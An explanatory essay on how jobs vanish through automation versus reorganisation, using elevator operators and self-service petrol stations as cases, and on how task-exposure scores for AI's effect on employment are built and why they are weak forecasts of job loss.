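# Jobs lost to reorganisation, and the limits of task-exposure forecasts for AI

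## Automation, reorganisation and the occupations that disappeared after 1950

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect employment usually start with a list of the tasks in an occupation. Researchers judge how many of these tasks an AI system could do or speed up, and combine the judgements into one number, an *exposure score*. For the United States, the task lists usually come from O*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks, skills and abilities each involves. Readers often take a high score as a sign that the occupation will shrink or vanish.

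Some jobs disappeared because machines became able to do the work, as that reading assumes. Others disappeared when an employer passed the tasks to colleagues or customers, dropped them from the process, sent them to another firm or cut the layer of management that performed them. New technology often prompted these changes, but they did not require a machine that could do the worker's job. Whether exposure scores can predict such losses depends first on what counts as automation.

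### Five terms and one test

A *task* is a single piece of work, such as matching an invoice to an order. A *role* is the set of tasks that an employer gives to one post. An *occupation* is a statistical category that groups similar roles across employers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps a file that assigns job titles to official occupations, and it groups "criminal law professor" with all other university law teachers. An employer can change a role in a week, but an occupation changes more slowly, and sometimes only because statisticians have redrawn the categories.

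*Automation* means that a machine takes over a task that people did. *Reorganisation* means a change in who does a task, where it is done, or whether it is needed at all. The task may pass to another employee, the customer or another firm, or it may no longer be done.

The table applies the question to five cases. The airline kiosk case comes from the economist James Bessen. The other four come from *False Alarmism* (2017), a history of US occupations since 1850 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that argues for faster innovation.

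| Who or what does the task afterwards? | Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A machine | Automation | Automatic pinsetters replaced the boys who set up bowling pins |
| Another employee | Reorganisation | In multiplex cinemas one projectionist took charge of several projectors |
| The customer | Reorganisation | Air travellers took over work from ticket agents at airport kiosks |
| Another firm | Reorganisation | Foreign producers replaced part of US factory output in the 2000s |
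| Nobody | Reorganisation | Cars with electronic systems seldom need the old mechanical tune-ups |

The kiosk is the most instructive of the five because it visibly uses a computer and still does not count as automation. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, says that it "transferred work from airline ticket agents to air travelers" and that this is not automation. Somebody still finds the booking and enters the details. Bessen's definition of automation is, if anything, broad, since it includes machines that only shorten the time a person needs for a task, but self-service may not save any time. A traveller who uses a kiosk twice a year may well take longer than an agent who did the task all day, and Bessen notes that self-service can increase the total labour involved.

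Bessen concludes from this that automation could in principle destroy jobs on a large scale, because it reduces the labour needed for each unit of output. A transfer of work can eliminate particular jobs, but he sees no particular reason to expect it to cause major losses overall. This argument holds for total labour but is less reassuring about paid labour, because travellers are not paid for the work they do at the kiosk. For agents, and for anyone forecasting their number, automation and transfer can lead to the same job losses.

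Technology often makes reorganisation possible, and the kiosk would not exist without cheap computers. Bessen also lists cheaper communication, which makes it easier to outsource work or send it abroad. The test for telling automation from reorganisation is therefore what happened to the task, not whether a machine was present.

The question of whether work was automated or passed to other people also has to be asked one task at a time. A washing machine automates washing the clothes, but the family now loads the machine and hangs out the laundry, tasks that a servant might once have done. ITIF attributes the fall in the number of US household workers up to the 1960s partly to such appliances and classes the whole loss as technological, although it was a mixture of automation and work transferred to the family. Typesetters' work was also divided, with some going to desktop publishing software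 and some to graphic designers.

The test does not apply to jobs lost because demand fell. When people stop buying a service, all its tasks end at once, so asking who does the work afterwards can't show a forecaster how it was arranged. Falling demand accounts for much of what happened to the occupations of 1950.

### Bessen's count

Bessen examined what had become of the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census by 2010. Many had disappeared, for various reasons. Demand for boardinghouse keepers fell, for example, and the technology telegraph operators used became obsolete. He thought the decline and disappearance of only one occupation, elevator operator, could "be largely attributed to automation".

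Bessen made the count to separate complete automation from partial automation. Forecasters had begun to treat the two as one, including Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, whose 2013 forecast started from 37 occupations they judged fully automatable. There was a great deal of automation between 1950 and 2010, but Bessen argues that almost all of it was partial. The distinction matters because a fully automated occupation must lose its jobs, while a partly automated one may gain them. He writes that in the nineteenth century machines took over 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. Cloth became cheaper, people bought much more of it, and the number of weavers rose.

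Bessen gave no total for the occupations that vanished. Press reports say that, besides elevator operators, 32 occupations were lost to falling demand and five to obsolete technology. Harthorne (2017), *Number of US Occupations Automated Since 1950*, a Newser article reprinted by Fox News, credits these figures to the business news site Quartz. Neither figure appears in the text of Quartz's article on Bessen's finding, *Since the 1950s, just one profession out of 270 has disappeared*, or in the passages describing the count in Bessen's May 2016 draft and October revision. The numbers may come from a Quartz chart, since one section of the Quartz article has a heading about what happened to the 1950 occupations, but until a better source is found they can be attributed only to the press. Harthorne also gives the period as 67 years, while Bessen's covers 60.

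If the figures are right, 38 of about 270 occupations, or 14 per cent, disappeared in six decades, and automation explains one of the 38. Journalists have drawn a reassuring lesson from this. Quartz expected the pattern to continue, and Charter's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away* used the count to introduce an interview with Bessen. The count does support the claim that machines seldom take over a whole occupation, but not the claim that occupations seldom disappear, because on the press figures 37 disappeared without being automated.

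It would be just as wrong to attribute the 37 lost occupations to reorganisation. The two other causes Bessen names are demand and obsolescence, and neither is a change in who does the work. However, these causes are sometimes hard to distinguish from reorganisation. If the service is defined as the telegram, demand collapsed and the telegraph operator's tasks lapsed with it. If it is defined as getting a message to another city, people still want the service but now send the message themselves, by telephone or keyboard, so the customer has taken over the operator's task. Both descriptions are true, so a count by cause depends on which one the person counting uses. Bessen's paper gives one example for each cause, too few to show where he drew the line.

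### How much weight the count can bear

Census categories were not designed to track the disappearance of occupations. When an occupation becomes too small, the Census Bureau combines it with others. Bessen notes this practice in a footnote and says he therefore examined every 1950 occupation that had since been renamed or absorbed into a broader category. His starting list of possible extinctions came from the Bureau's classification decisions, which he then had to interpret.

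Such decisions can mislead. ITIF found that the number of decorators and window dressers had grown for at least 70 years up to 1960 and then dropped to zero in 1970. It attributed the zero to recoding and removed that decade's change from its figures. It also found 3,765 college presidents and deans in 1930, none in 1940 and 5,728 in 1950. IPUMS USA's *OCC1950*, a guide from the University of Minnesota project that makes old census records comparable, calls translating recent occupation codes into the 1950 scheme "particularly problematic for 1980 onward", because the Census Bureau reorganised its categories in 1980 and again in 2000. Bessen mapped occupations forward from 1950, but his mapping had to span the same two reorganisations.

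The categories also differ enormously in size, though each counts as one of the 271. In a 1 per cent sample of the 1950 census, IPUMS USA's *Codes and Frequencies* lists 16 midwives, 228 boarding-house keepers, 353 telegraph operators and 1,041 elevator operators. It also lists 78,953 people under "operatives and kindred workers" not classified elsewhere, a catch-all for machine operators and similar workers. A job that employed thousands could disappear within this catch-all while the category itself remained.

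Bowling pinsetting was also completely automated. ITIF reports that tens of thousands of young men and boys set pins by hand in the 1940s, until an automatic machine from AMF eliminated the need for them. The 1950 classification did not list pinsetters separately, so Bessen could not have identified their disappearance by 2010. His count of one fully automated occupation is therefore a minimum.

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller, 2021) shows that the jobs within an occupational category can change while the category remains. The Census Bureau keeps an index of about 30,000 job titles, which its coders use to sort people's own descriptions of their work into a few hundred published occupations. Coders add a title when enough people report it. "Technician, fingernail", for example, was added in 2000 under a broad category for personal appearance workers. By comparing successive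 editions of the index, the paper estimates that most people now work in kinds of job that have appeared since 1940. MIT News' *Most work is new work, US census data shows* puts the share at about six in ten. The method tracks new titles, so it gives no matching figure for titles that have disappeared.

The largest omission from Bessen's count is occupations that shrank without disappearing. ITIF reports that the United States had 180,000 travel agents around 2000 and just over 90,000 in 2015, after customers began to book online. The work went to customers, and the number of jobs lost was close to the number of elevator operators at that occupation's height, but Bessen's count includes none of these losses.

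Economists who want to include shrinkage measure *churn*, the total movement of jobs between occupations. ITIF's main version compares each occupation with the labour market as a whole:

churn = Σ |Jᵢ′ − (1 + g)Jᵢ| ÷ Σ Jᵢ

Here Jᵢ and Jᵢ′ are the numbers of jobs in occupation *i* at the start and end of a decade, and *g* is the growth rate of all jobs. An occupation that grows by 4 per cent while total employment grows by 10 per cent adds 6 per cent of its starting size to the numerator, even though it has lost no jobs. By this measure, with the 2010 census categories, churn peaked at 46 per cent in the 1960s and fell to 18 per cent in the 2000s. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) built their own churn measure and also found that change has slowed in recent decades. They judged the years from 1940 to 1970, when farm employment was still falling and manual workers were leaving the railroads, to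 be more disruptive than the end of the nineteenth century. Much of the churn in Bessen's six decades therefore came early, and most of it took place in occupations that still exist.

Churn does not show why occupations grew or shrank. ITIF assigned causes by hand, occupation by occupation, and called the result a judgement call. For the 2000s it assumed that trade caused half of the losses in manufacturing occupations. Nobody has yet produced a long series that covers shrinkage and also separates automation from reorganisation. Forecasters can therefore know roughly how much the occupational structure changed after 1950, but can only make an informed guess at how much of that change came from automation.

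### The elevator operators

Bessen's one case, the elevator operator, is the closest example in the census record of an occupation that machines abolished. ITIF puts the number of elevator operators at 497 in 1870, 114,473 in 1950 and essentially zero by 1990.

Driverless elevators existed long before the number of elevator operators declined. An early operator drove the car, stopped it at the landing and shut the door. A broadcast transcript from New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) describes passengers who leapt into a moving car and fell before the operator had time to stop. Manufacturers added safety bumpers and automatic stopping, and by 1900 they had an elevator that needed no driver, but people walked out when they saw nobody at the controls.

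Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* lists eight steps for a passenger using one of these machines: press the call button, open the doors, get in, close the doors, press the button for the floor, open the doors, get out, and close the doors again. The car answered only one call at a time, so it was unsuitable for busy buildings. In 1925, engineers at the elevator manufacturer Otis removed that limit with "collective control", a system that stored calls and picked up everyone travelling in the same direction. Operatorless elevators also saved wages. An Otis representative estimated in 1927 that two elevators running day and night needed four operators, at about $4,000 a year.

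Otis sold the new system in two versions, one for buildings that wanted to keep an operator. In that version the doors opened by power and the operator closed them with a lever. Some owners chose dual control, with an operator for the morning, noon and evening rush and push buttons for the rest of the day, which turned a full-time job into a part-time one. According to Elevator World's *The Same as It Was*, operators stayed on partly because they were still needed for some essential operations and partly because passengers felt safer with them there.

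A forecaster who scored occupations by their tasks in 1926 would have ranked elevator operators among the most exposed to automation, because automatic elevators were already on sale. Yet the occupation lasted for decades more and was larger in 1950 than ever before. Tall buildings were multiplying, and each new bank of elevators could still require new operators.

New York's elevator operators went on strike in 1945, which kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs, according to the fuller transcript from WLRN (2015), and cost the city $100 million in lost taxes. Automatic doors followed in 1948. The Health Care Blog quotes the elevator engineer Stephen Nichols, who dates the first operatorless elevator to 1950, in an office building in Dallas. Nichols probably meant an elevator whose doors passengers didn't have to work either, since his date otherwise conflicts with Gray's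 history. Owners had a reason to do without operators after the strike and the means to do so once doors were automatic, but the dates are too close together to show which mattered more.

After that the job disappeared quickly in the big cities. By 1953 a Chicago union of 4,000 operators and starters had begun a campaign against automatic elevators, according to a press clipping in the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about new technology. Ten years later, in a report reproduced by Realtime1960s, a New York union president said that the number of elevator operators in the city had fallen from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000. He expected the remaining jobs to be gone within a decade.

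Most of the elevator operator's work was automated, but a small part passed to passengers. Machines took over driving the elevator, levelling it and eventually opening and closing the doors. Passengers took over entering the floor, pressing a button instead of telling the operator. This small task is why ITIF can call the machine a "self-service" elevator while Bessen classes it as automation. Passengers did more of the work between 1900 and the 1940s, when they opened and closed the doors themselves in many buildings.

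Operators had also watched over the car. The 1963 report describes young women who would not board an elevator until half a dozen people were inside, and newer buildings that had installed television cameras. So cameras and fellow passengers took over part of the operator's work, and part of it was no longer done. The official job description that Information Technology Associates reproduce for freight elevators also includes loading the car and moving goods with a hand truck, and an automatic elevator does neither.

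Bessen attributes the disappearance of elevator operators largely to automation, which is fair for passenger elevators, since the machine does what took up most of the operator's day. But owners could dismiss the operator only once passengers were willing to press the buttons themselves and ride without an attendant, which happened about half a century after the machine was built.

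## How a task-exposure score is calculated

To calculate a task-exposure score, a forecaster needs a list of the tasks in an occupation, a rule for deciding which of them a machine could handle, and a way to combine the answers. Many forecasters of AI's effects start from *GPTs are GPTs*, in which Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) scored the occupations in O*NET for their exposure to large language models (LLMs). These are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they produce text and code in response to written instructions. Most of the team worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the journal *Science* published a version in 2024. In *AI Exposure Scores*, a review from the AI company Cohere, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) call the result the most widely cited estimate of its kind, but add that people who cite the scores do not always include the original caveats.

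### Labelling the tasks

Eloundou and colleagues used version 27.2 of O*NET, which lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Each task is a short statement, such as "Cash checks and process credit card advances for patrons" for gambling cage workers. O*NET also links most tasks to one or more of 2,087 broader "detailed work activities", which very different jobs can share. For example, cage workers and online merchants both execute financial transactions, but the merchant can do so entirely at a computer.

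For each task or activity, an annotator imagined a worker of average expertise with a laptop and an LLM. The annotator judged whether the worker could finish in half the time or less at the same quality, and chose a label:

- E0, no exposure: the LLM would not halve the time, or the quality would fall.
- E1, direct exposure: the LLM alone, through an interface such as ChatGPT, could at least halve the time.
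- E2, exposure with added software: the LLM alone could not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.

The full rubric has another label, E3, for tasks that need an AI system to read or create images. Eloundou and colleagues merged it with E2 in their analyses.

"GPTs are GPTs" describes its 50 per cent threshold as somewhat arbitrary. Annotators found it easy to apply, and the team preferred a high threshold because it expected real savings to fall short of its estimates. The scores therefore leave out smaller savings, so a task that AI could shorten by 40 per cent is rated E0, the same as laying a roof.

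E2 is the loosest label, because annotators could use it wherever "it is easy to imagine additional software" that would do the job. One of the rubric's examples is contract negotiation, in which each party could dictate its position and an LLM could then resolve the disputes. The rubric states that many people would have to adopt new tools for this to work. Both sides would therefore have to reorganise how they negotiate, but the task is scored as if one worker had simply become faster.

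Eloundou and colleagues collected two sets of labels. For the first, they labelled the plainly physical activities themselves and hired annotators with experience reviewing LLM output to label the rest. These annotators mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to. For the second, GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, labelled every task together with its occupation. The team had adjusted GPT-4's instructions to bring its labels closer to a sample of human ones.

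Humans and GPT-4 agreed 81 per cent of the time on whether a task was E1. Each chose E1 for about 15 per cent of tasks, and two raters choosing at random at that rate would agree about 75 per cent of the time. Humans and GPT-4 agreed on the exact label, E0, E1 or E2, for 66 per cent of tasks. Their averages for whole occupations matched better, so the scores are more trustworthy for comparing occupations than for judging any one task.

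### Weighting and adding the labels

The score for an occupation is a weighted sum:

exposure = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of task *i*, and the weights in an occupation add up to 1. The value sᵢ is 1 for an E1 task and 0 for an E0 task. For an E2 task it is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher has to choose, which Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, call δ (delta). Eloundou and colleagues report three versions of the sum:

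- α (alpha) sets δ to 0 and counts only E1 tasks.
- β (beta) sets δ to 0.5 and counts E1 tasks plus half of E2.
- ζ (zeta) sets δ to 1 and counts E1 and E2 tasks in full.

*GPTs are GPTs* uses β unless otherwise stated. β gives E2 tasks half weight because somebody has to invest in the extra software before those tasks speed up, but the figure of one half does not come from a measurement.

Researchers also choose how to weight the tasks. O*NET marks some tasks as core and others as supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues usually give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. In some results they weight all tasks equally, and they acknowledge that ignoring importance has odd effects, such as a fairly high score for barbers. Mouchel and colleagues instead weight each task by its share of working time, which they estimate from O*NET's surveys of how often workers do it.

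An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose an invoice clerk has five tasks, and the weights are shares of the clerk's working time.

| Task | Weight | Label | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write replies to suppliers' questions | 0.35 | E1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Turn the text of invoices into standard records | 0.25 | E1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Match invoices to orders in the firm's database | 0.20 | E2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
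| Settle disputed deliveries in person at the warehouse | 0.10 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| File paper originals | 0.10 | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

An E1 label means only that an LLM could cut the time for a task by at least half, so none of these totals is the share of the clerk's time that AI would save. The E1 tasks take 60 per cent of the clerk's week, so the smallest saving consistent with the labels is 30 per cent of the week. With the extra software it rises to 40 per cent. The β score of 0.70 is even harder to convert into time saved, because a clerk with 70 per cent of the work at E1 and none at E2 would get the same score.

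### From occupations to workers

Eloundou and colleagues then matched the occupations to Bureau of Labor Statistics employment figures, which mainly cover employees in the formal economy, and counted the workers in occupations above a threshold. If a country had 1,000 invoice clerks, all of them would count as more than half exposed, even one who mostly did filing and made trips to the warehouse.

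The headline result of *GPTs are GPTs* was that about 80 per cent of US workers were in occupations with at least 10 per cent of tasks exposed, and about 19 per cent in occupations with at least half. These figures use β, which gives E2 tasks half weight, so an occupation reaches the 10 per cent threshold if a fifth of its tasks are E2 and none are E1. The result also depends heavily on which sum is used. By the human labels, 3 per cent of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed under α, and 49 per cent under ζ. In the *Science* version, the range is from 1.8 per cent of jobs to just over 46 per cent.

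Researchers can also average exposure scores across workers. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) multiply each occupation's score by its number of workers, add the results and divide by total employment. Using scores from the International Labour Organization, they get national averages from 0.14 for Burundi to 0.37 for Luxembourg. An average avoids the sharp cutoff at 50 per cent, but it cannot show whether exposure is spread across the workforce or concentrated in a few occupations.

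The 80 and 19 per cent figures are out of date because the 2023 rubric behind them described a model that could handle about 2,000 words of context and had no facts from the past year. Mouchel and colleagues rewrote the rubric for a 2026 system that browses the web and works in ordinary office software. Seven openly available models then labelled 18,796 pairs of occupation and task, with access to news reports, research abstracts and facts about the workplace. Each model had to split a task into parts and base the label on the part that takes most of the time.

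The team published one version of the index that averages the seven models and another that weights them to fit records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. In the fitted version, 23.0 per cent of US workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5, compared with 29.9 per cent in the simple average. The same calculation with GPT-4's labels from 2023 gives 27.7 per cent. That is higher than the original 19 per cent, probably in part because Eloundou and colleagues treated the human labels as their main results.

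It may seem odd that the estimate barely moved, or even fell, after three years of rapid progress in AI. The explanation lies in E2. GPT-4 gave 41 per cent of tasks an E2 or E3 label in 2023, and the 2026 models gave these labels to between 12 and 24 per cent. Six of the seven newer models gave *more* tasks an E1 label than GPT-4 had. They credited AI with more that it could already do and with much less that future software might add. The count of exposed workers therefore depends heavily on δ:

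| Value of δ | 2023 labels | 2026 labels, simple average | 2026 labels, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

Mouchel and colleagues conclude that data cannot settle the right value of δ, because δ expresses how much unrealised potential ought to count today. They also warn that the seven models they used for labelling are much smaller than the leading systems being assessed, which may have made the labels too cautious.

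The choice of labelling model can affect scores as much as the choice of δ. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the 2023 rubric to three newer models and found that the highest mean exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, Yin reports that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14 to 51 per cent across four labelling models.

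*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) compares three current models under its own rubric. It finds occupation averages between 29 and 33 on a 100-point scale, and a correlation of about 0.91 with the 2023 β. The correlation drops to about 0.4 among tasks that the models did not rule out as physical, so much of the agreement between scores comes from ruling out physical tasks.

In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tried to make the judgement less of a guess by having an LLM play the worker, break each task into steps, and estimate the time for each step with and without a chatbot. For taking restaurant reservations, an updated version of the 2023 rubric gave a time saving of 80 to 100 per cent. The step-by-step method gave 0 to 25 per cent, because a chatbot with no link to the restaurant's systems does little to help a host update the waiting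 list and call people back. By this method, workers in 46.6 per cent of occupations could save at least a quarter of their time on at least half of their tasks, against 68.7 per cent by the updated rubric. An LLM still supplies the estimates, but readers can check the steps.

### Scores built from abilities, patents and usage records

Some researchers calculate exposure without labelling tasks. The computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues used crowdsourced ratings to help link advances in AI to the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which compares seven exposure measures, they scored 774 occupations and rescaled the scores to an average of zero. The scores rank occupations against one another but do not measure the share of a job that AI could do. Eloundou and colleagues found almost no relationship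 between Felten's scores and their own after allowing for other measures.

The economist Michael Webb compared the text of patents with descriptions of tasks, reasoning that patents show what inventors are trying to make machines do. He produced separate scores for software, robots and AI. Occupations that score high for robots tend to score low for LLMs, so the same occupation can be rated highly "exposed to technology" in one study and barely exposed in another.

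Some newer scores start from records of what people do with AI. *Working with AI* (2025), by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, all then at Microsoft, matched conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot to the activities in each occupation. In 2026 Anthropic published a similar measure, *observed exposure*, which counts a task only if work-related use of Claude for it passes a minimum and the 2023 study labelled it as exposed. Use that hands the task over to Claude entirely gets full weight, and use that assists a person gets half. Anthropic then averages the tasks, weighting each by the time it takes.

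The two kinds of score differ widely. In computer and mathematical occupations, Anthropic puts theoretical exposure at 94 per cent and observed exposure at 33 per cent. About 30 per cent of US workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have an observed score of zero. A low observed score does not prove that AI cannot do the work, since people may use another company's product or may not have started using AI for it yet. For example, Anthropic had never seen Claude authorise a prescription refill, but it agrees with the 2023 label that an LLM could speed up the task.

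Observed exposure also depends on the older scores, because a task labelled E0 in 2023 counts as zero however often people use Claude for it. This excludes little Claude use in practice, since such tasks made up 3 per cent of the total. But it means that observed exposure is not independent evidence of how many people have adopted AI, as *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out about a hybrid score of this type.

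### From exposure to a forecast of job loss

Eloundou and colleagues define exposure as "a proxy for potential economic impact" and do not distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that displaces them. They do not predict when firms will adopt LLMs, and they note that a high score does not necessarily mean AI can fully automate the tasks. They are also unsure how far an occupation can be broken down into tasks, and write that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if the breakdown misrepresents how people work.

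Later researchers repeat the warning. Murugan and colleagues state that their measure does not forecast adoption, wages or job losses. In *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review of the field, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues object that exposure measures capture whether automation is feasible but ignore the economic, legal and social factors that decide whether it happens.

The public often reads the scores as forecasts of job losses. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas describes AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's dashboard, which ranked occupations by how digital their work is. It spread on social media as a ranking of doomed jobs, and Karpathy had to explain that he had never meant it as a forecast. Imas writes that when people hear a job is 80 per cent exposed, they picture 80 per cent of it disappearing.

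To get from the invoice clerk's 0.70 to a prediction about clerks' jobs, a forecaster has to add assumptions that are not in the formula:

- Tasks are independent, so speeding up one does not change the others.
- Time saved becomes posts cut.
- The boundary of the job is fixed, so the same tasks belong to the clerk before and after.

The clerk's tasks are not independent. If an LLM misreads an invoice, the clerk finds the mistake when trying to match the invoice to an order, and spends the time saved on the first task on the second. The links between tasks can also save time. Better records might lead to fewer questions from suppliers, which would shrink the clerk's largest task even though nobody had applied AI to it. Imas thinks that adding up tasks as if they were separable is wrong for most real jobs, and economists have proposed other formulas that allow for the links.

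Saving time does not necessarily reduce the number of jobs. A firm that saved ten clerks 30 per cent of their time could process the same invoices with seven. If the number of invoices then grew by 43 per cent, it would need all ten again, much as new buildings kept elevator operators in work until 1950. A firm with a single clerk would save a day and a half each week and still need the clerk. It would also have to buy the software and change its routines before it saved any time.

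The fixed boundary is the assumption that matters most for jobs lost to reorganisation. Without using an LLM, the firm could ask suppliers to enter their own invoices on its website, let the warehouse supervisor settle disputed deliveries, and stop keeping paper records. Most of the clerk's work would then have gone to other people or ended, and the firm might not need a clerk at all. The clerk's exposure score would be 0.70 whether or not the firm made these changes.

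## Tasks passed to other workers or to customers

Many real jobs have shrunk the way the invented invoice clerk's might, with the work passing to other employees or to customers, who do it unpaid. An employer pays a specialist because a task takes skill or equipment that others lack. A cheaper tool or a simpler interface then makes the task easy enough for someone already there, such as the colleague who asked for the work or the customer who came in for it. The employer cuts the specialist's post, although a person still does the work.

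Passing a task to another worker or to the customer can save the employer money even if the new person is slower. It removes a *hand-off*, in which one worker passes unfinished work to another, along with the time and errors involved. It also removes paid waiting, since a specialist on shift earns a wage between jobs, while a customer arrives only when there is something to do.

### Petrol-station attendants

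Fifty years ago most American drivers stayed in the car while an attendant filled the tank, took the money and often checked the oil and belts. *Customer-Employee Substitution* (Basker, Foster and Klimek, 2017) quotes a 1972 children's book in which an attendant named Jim also sets up tyre displays, gives out maps and keeps candy bars for travellers.

The three economists worked at the US Census Bureau and used the individual returns that petrol stations sent to its Census of Retail Trade every five years. Each return gave the number of employees in one week of March, the number of pumps, how many were self-service, and the gallons sold at each level of service. The sample has about 152,700 returns from 109,300 stations for 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992, and covers roughly a third of all stations in each year. These stations had about 20 per cent more staff than average and more often belonged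 to chains, so the results may fit small independent stations less well.

Self-service began at a Los Angeles station in 1947, but in 1969 only about 1 per cent of stations offered it. The published census totals show how fast it spread after that:

| Year | Stations offering some self-service | Places selling petrol | People employed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 8.2% | not available | not available |
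| 1977 | 38.3% | 151,661 | 721,300 |
| 1982 | 58.7% | 129,578 | 698,556 |
| 1987 | 70.5% | 135,041 | 850,189 |
| 1992 | 79.9% | 128,339 | 817,263 |
| 1997 | not available | 126,889 | 922,062 |

The self-service percentages leave out convenience stores that also sold petrol, while the other two columns include them.

Payment by card at the pump came too late to explain the switch to self-service. Mobil installed more card readers than any other company, yet in 1993 fewer than a quarter of its stations had them. Basker and colleagues point to the oil shocks of 1974 and 1979, which probably made drivers keener on even a small discount. Cars also needed fewer checks, and from the 1980s newer models had oil warning lights. Stations converted more of their pumps where the minimum wage was higher, which suggests that owners wanted to save on wages.

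To estimate the saving, Basker and colleagues related each station's employment to its sales:

workers = c + a·F + b·S + other station characteristics

Here F is the station's yearly full-service sales and S its self-service sales, both in units of 278,460 gallons. One attendant would pump that much in a year by serving cars nonstop for 34 hours a week, at four minutes and 10.5 gallons per car. The constant c covers the staff the station needs regardless of sales. Many stations had rounded their sales figures, which lowers the estimates of *a* and *b*, so the team used the number of pumps to correct for this.

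In the preferred version of the calculation, *a* (full service) is about 1.58 and *b* (self-service) about 1.22, so self-service took 23 per cent fewer attendants to sell the same amount of petrol. A station selling 700,000 gallons a year would need four attendants with full service and three with self-service, and its drivers would do the work of the fourth. The size of the saving is uncertain, because in other versions *a* is between 1.2 and 2.1 times *b*, which gives a saving of between a sixth and a half.

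Total employment at petrol stations rose as customers took over pumping their own petrol, but the number of attendants fell. Stations became larger, closed their repair shops, opened convenience stores and kept longer hours, so they needed other kinds of staff. In the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households, the share of petrol-station workers who called themselves attendants fell from about 46 per cent in 1979 to 27 per cent in 1992. Applying these shares to the census totals gives a fall from about 330,000 attendants to 220,000, but this estimate is rough because the survey is not designed to represent groups this small.

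Petrol stations employed 16,070 service attendants in May 2023, fewer than 2 per cent of their workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. Some of the decline in attendants is a change of job title, because the Bureau's category excludes cashiers. Someone who stopped pumping petrol and moved to the till at the same station is no longer counted as an attendant.

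Basker and colleagues regard the work of service station attendants as hard to automate, because it takes a person on the spot who can cope with different cars and understand what the driver wants. That person can be the customer, whom they call "the one person who is guaranteed to be on site". On this account, owners passed the work to customers because they could not automate it. Under exposure scores, however, work that is hard to automate counts as protected. A rubric like the one in "GPTs are GPTs" would class filling a tank or changing a tyre as physical and therefore unexposed, and a forecaster using something similar in 1969 would have rated attendants as safe.

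### The self-service bans in New Jersey and Oregon

New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and Oregon in 1951, and filling a tank remained a paid job there for decades after drivers elsewhere had taken it over. Between 1977 and 1992, fewer than 5 per cent of pumps were self-service in places with a ban, compared with 70 per cent in places without one. The share of station workers who called themselves attendants rose from 43 to 60 per cent in the two states while it fell across the country, although the sample for the two states is small. Drivers in New Jersey could have worked a pump as well as drivers in Pennsylvania, so the difference came from the law rather than the technology.

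Oregon has since given up most of its ban. A 2015 law first let drivers in counties with fewer than 40,000 people fill their own tanks at night, and in 2017 the legislature removed the time limits for small counties in the east of the state. In August 2023 the governor signed a law that extended self-service to the whole state, which left New Jersey as the only state with a ban (Fortune, 2023). According to the State of Oregon's *Self-Serve Fueling*, drivers in 20 rural counties may now serve themselves at any station. In the other 16 counties, a station may convert up to half of its pumps to self-service, but it must staff the rest and charge the same price for both kinds of service.

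An owner in those 16 counties who offers self-service therefore still has to pay an attendant, and drivers get no discount for doing the work. This may be why there is no sign so far that attendants have lost jobs because of the law. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5,950 service attendants in Oregon in May 2023, including those at garages and car dealers. America by Numbers' *Automotive and Watercraft Service Attendants Salary in Oregon*, a web page that repeats the Bureau's data, gives 6,270 for 2025. The Bureau's count for New Jersey fell from 10,180 in 2020 to 8,910 in 2023 with no change in the law, so a change of the size seen in Oregon proves little either way.

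New Jersey's ban on self-service gas was still in force in July 2026, when Deminski (2026), in *More Buc-ee’s opening but not in NJ for this very dumb reason*, blamed it for keeping the Texas chain of travel stops out of the state. A bill introduced that January, summarised in LegiPlex's *New Jersey Senate Bill S1047* (2026), would let drivers choose between self-service and full service, though stations with more than four dispensers would have to offer full service at certain hours. The bill is unlikely to pass. Lakewood Alerts' *New Jersey Assembly Leader Slams Door on Self-Serve Gas Push* quotes the Speaker of the Assembly, Craig Coughlin, as saying that no such bill will come up while he is Speaker, because "thousands and thousands of jobs" would be lost.

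The Bureau's data make the Speaker's number plausible for attendants. Service attendants' share of jobs is about 3.5 times as high in New Jersey as in the country as a whole. At the national rate, the state would have had about 2,600 attendants in 2023, some 6,000 fewer than it did. The net loss from repeal would probably be smaller, since stations elsewhere hire cashiers and shop staff. State senator Jon Bramnick, who put forward a repeal bill in 2025, conceded that some jobs would be lost but told CBS News (*New Jersey state senator reintroduces bill*, 2025) that he did not expect "a few less attendants" to change the job market.

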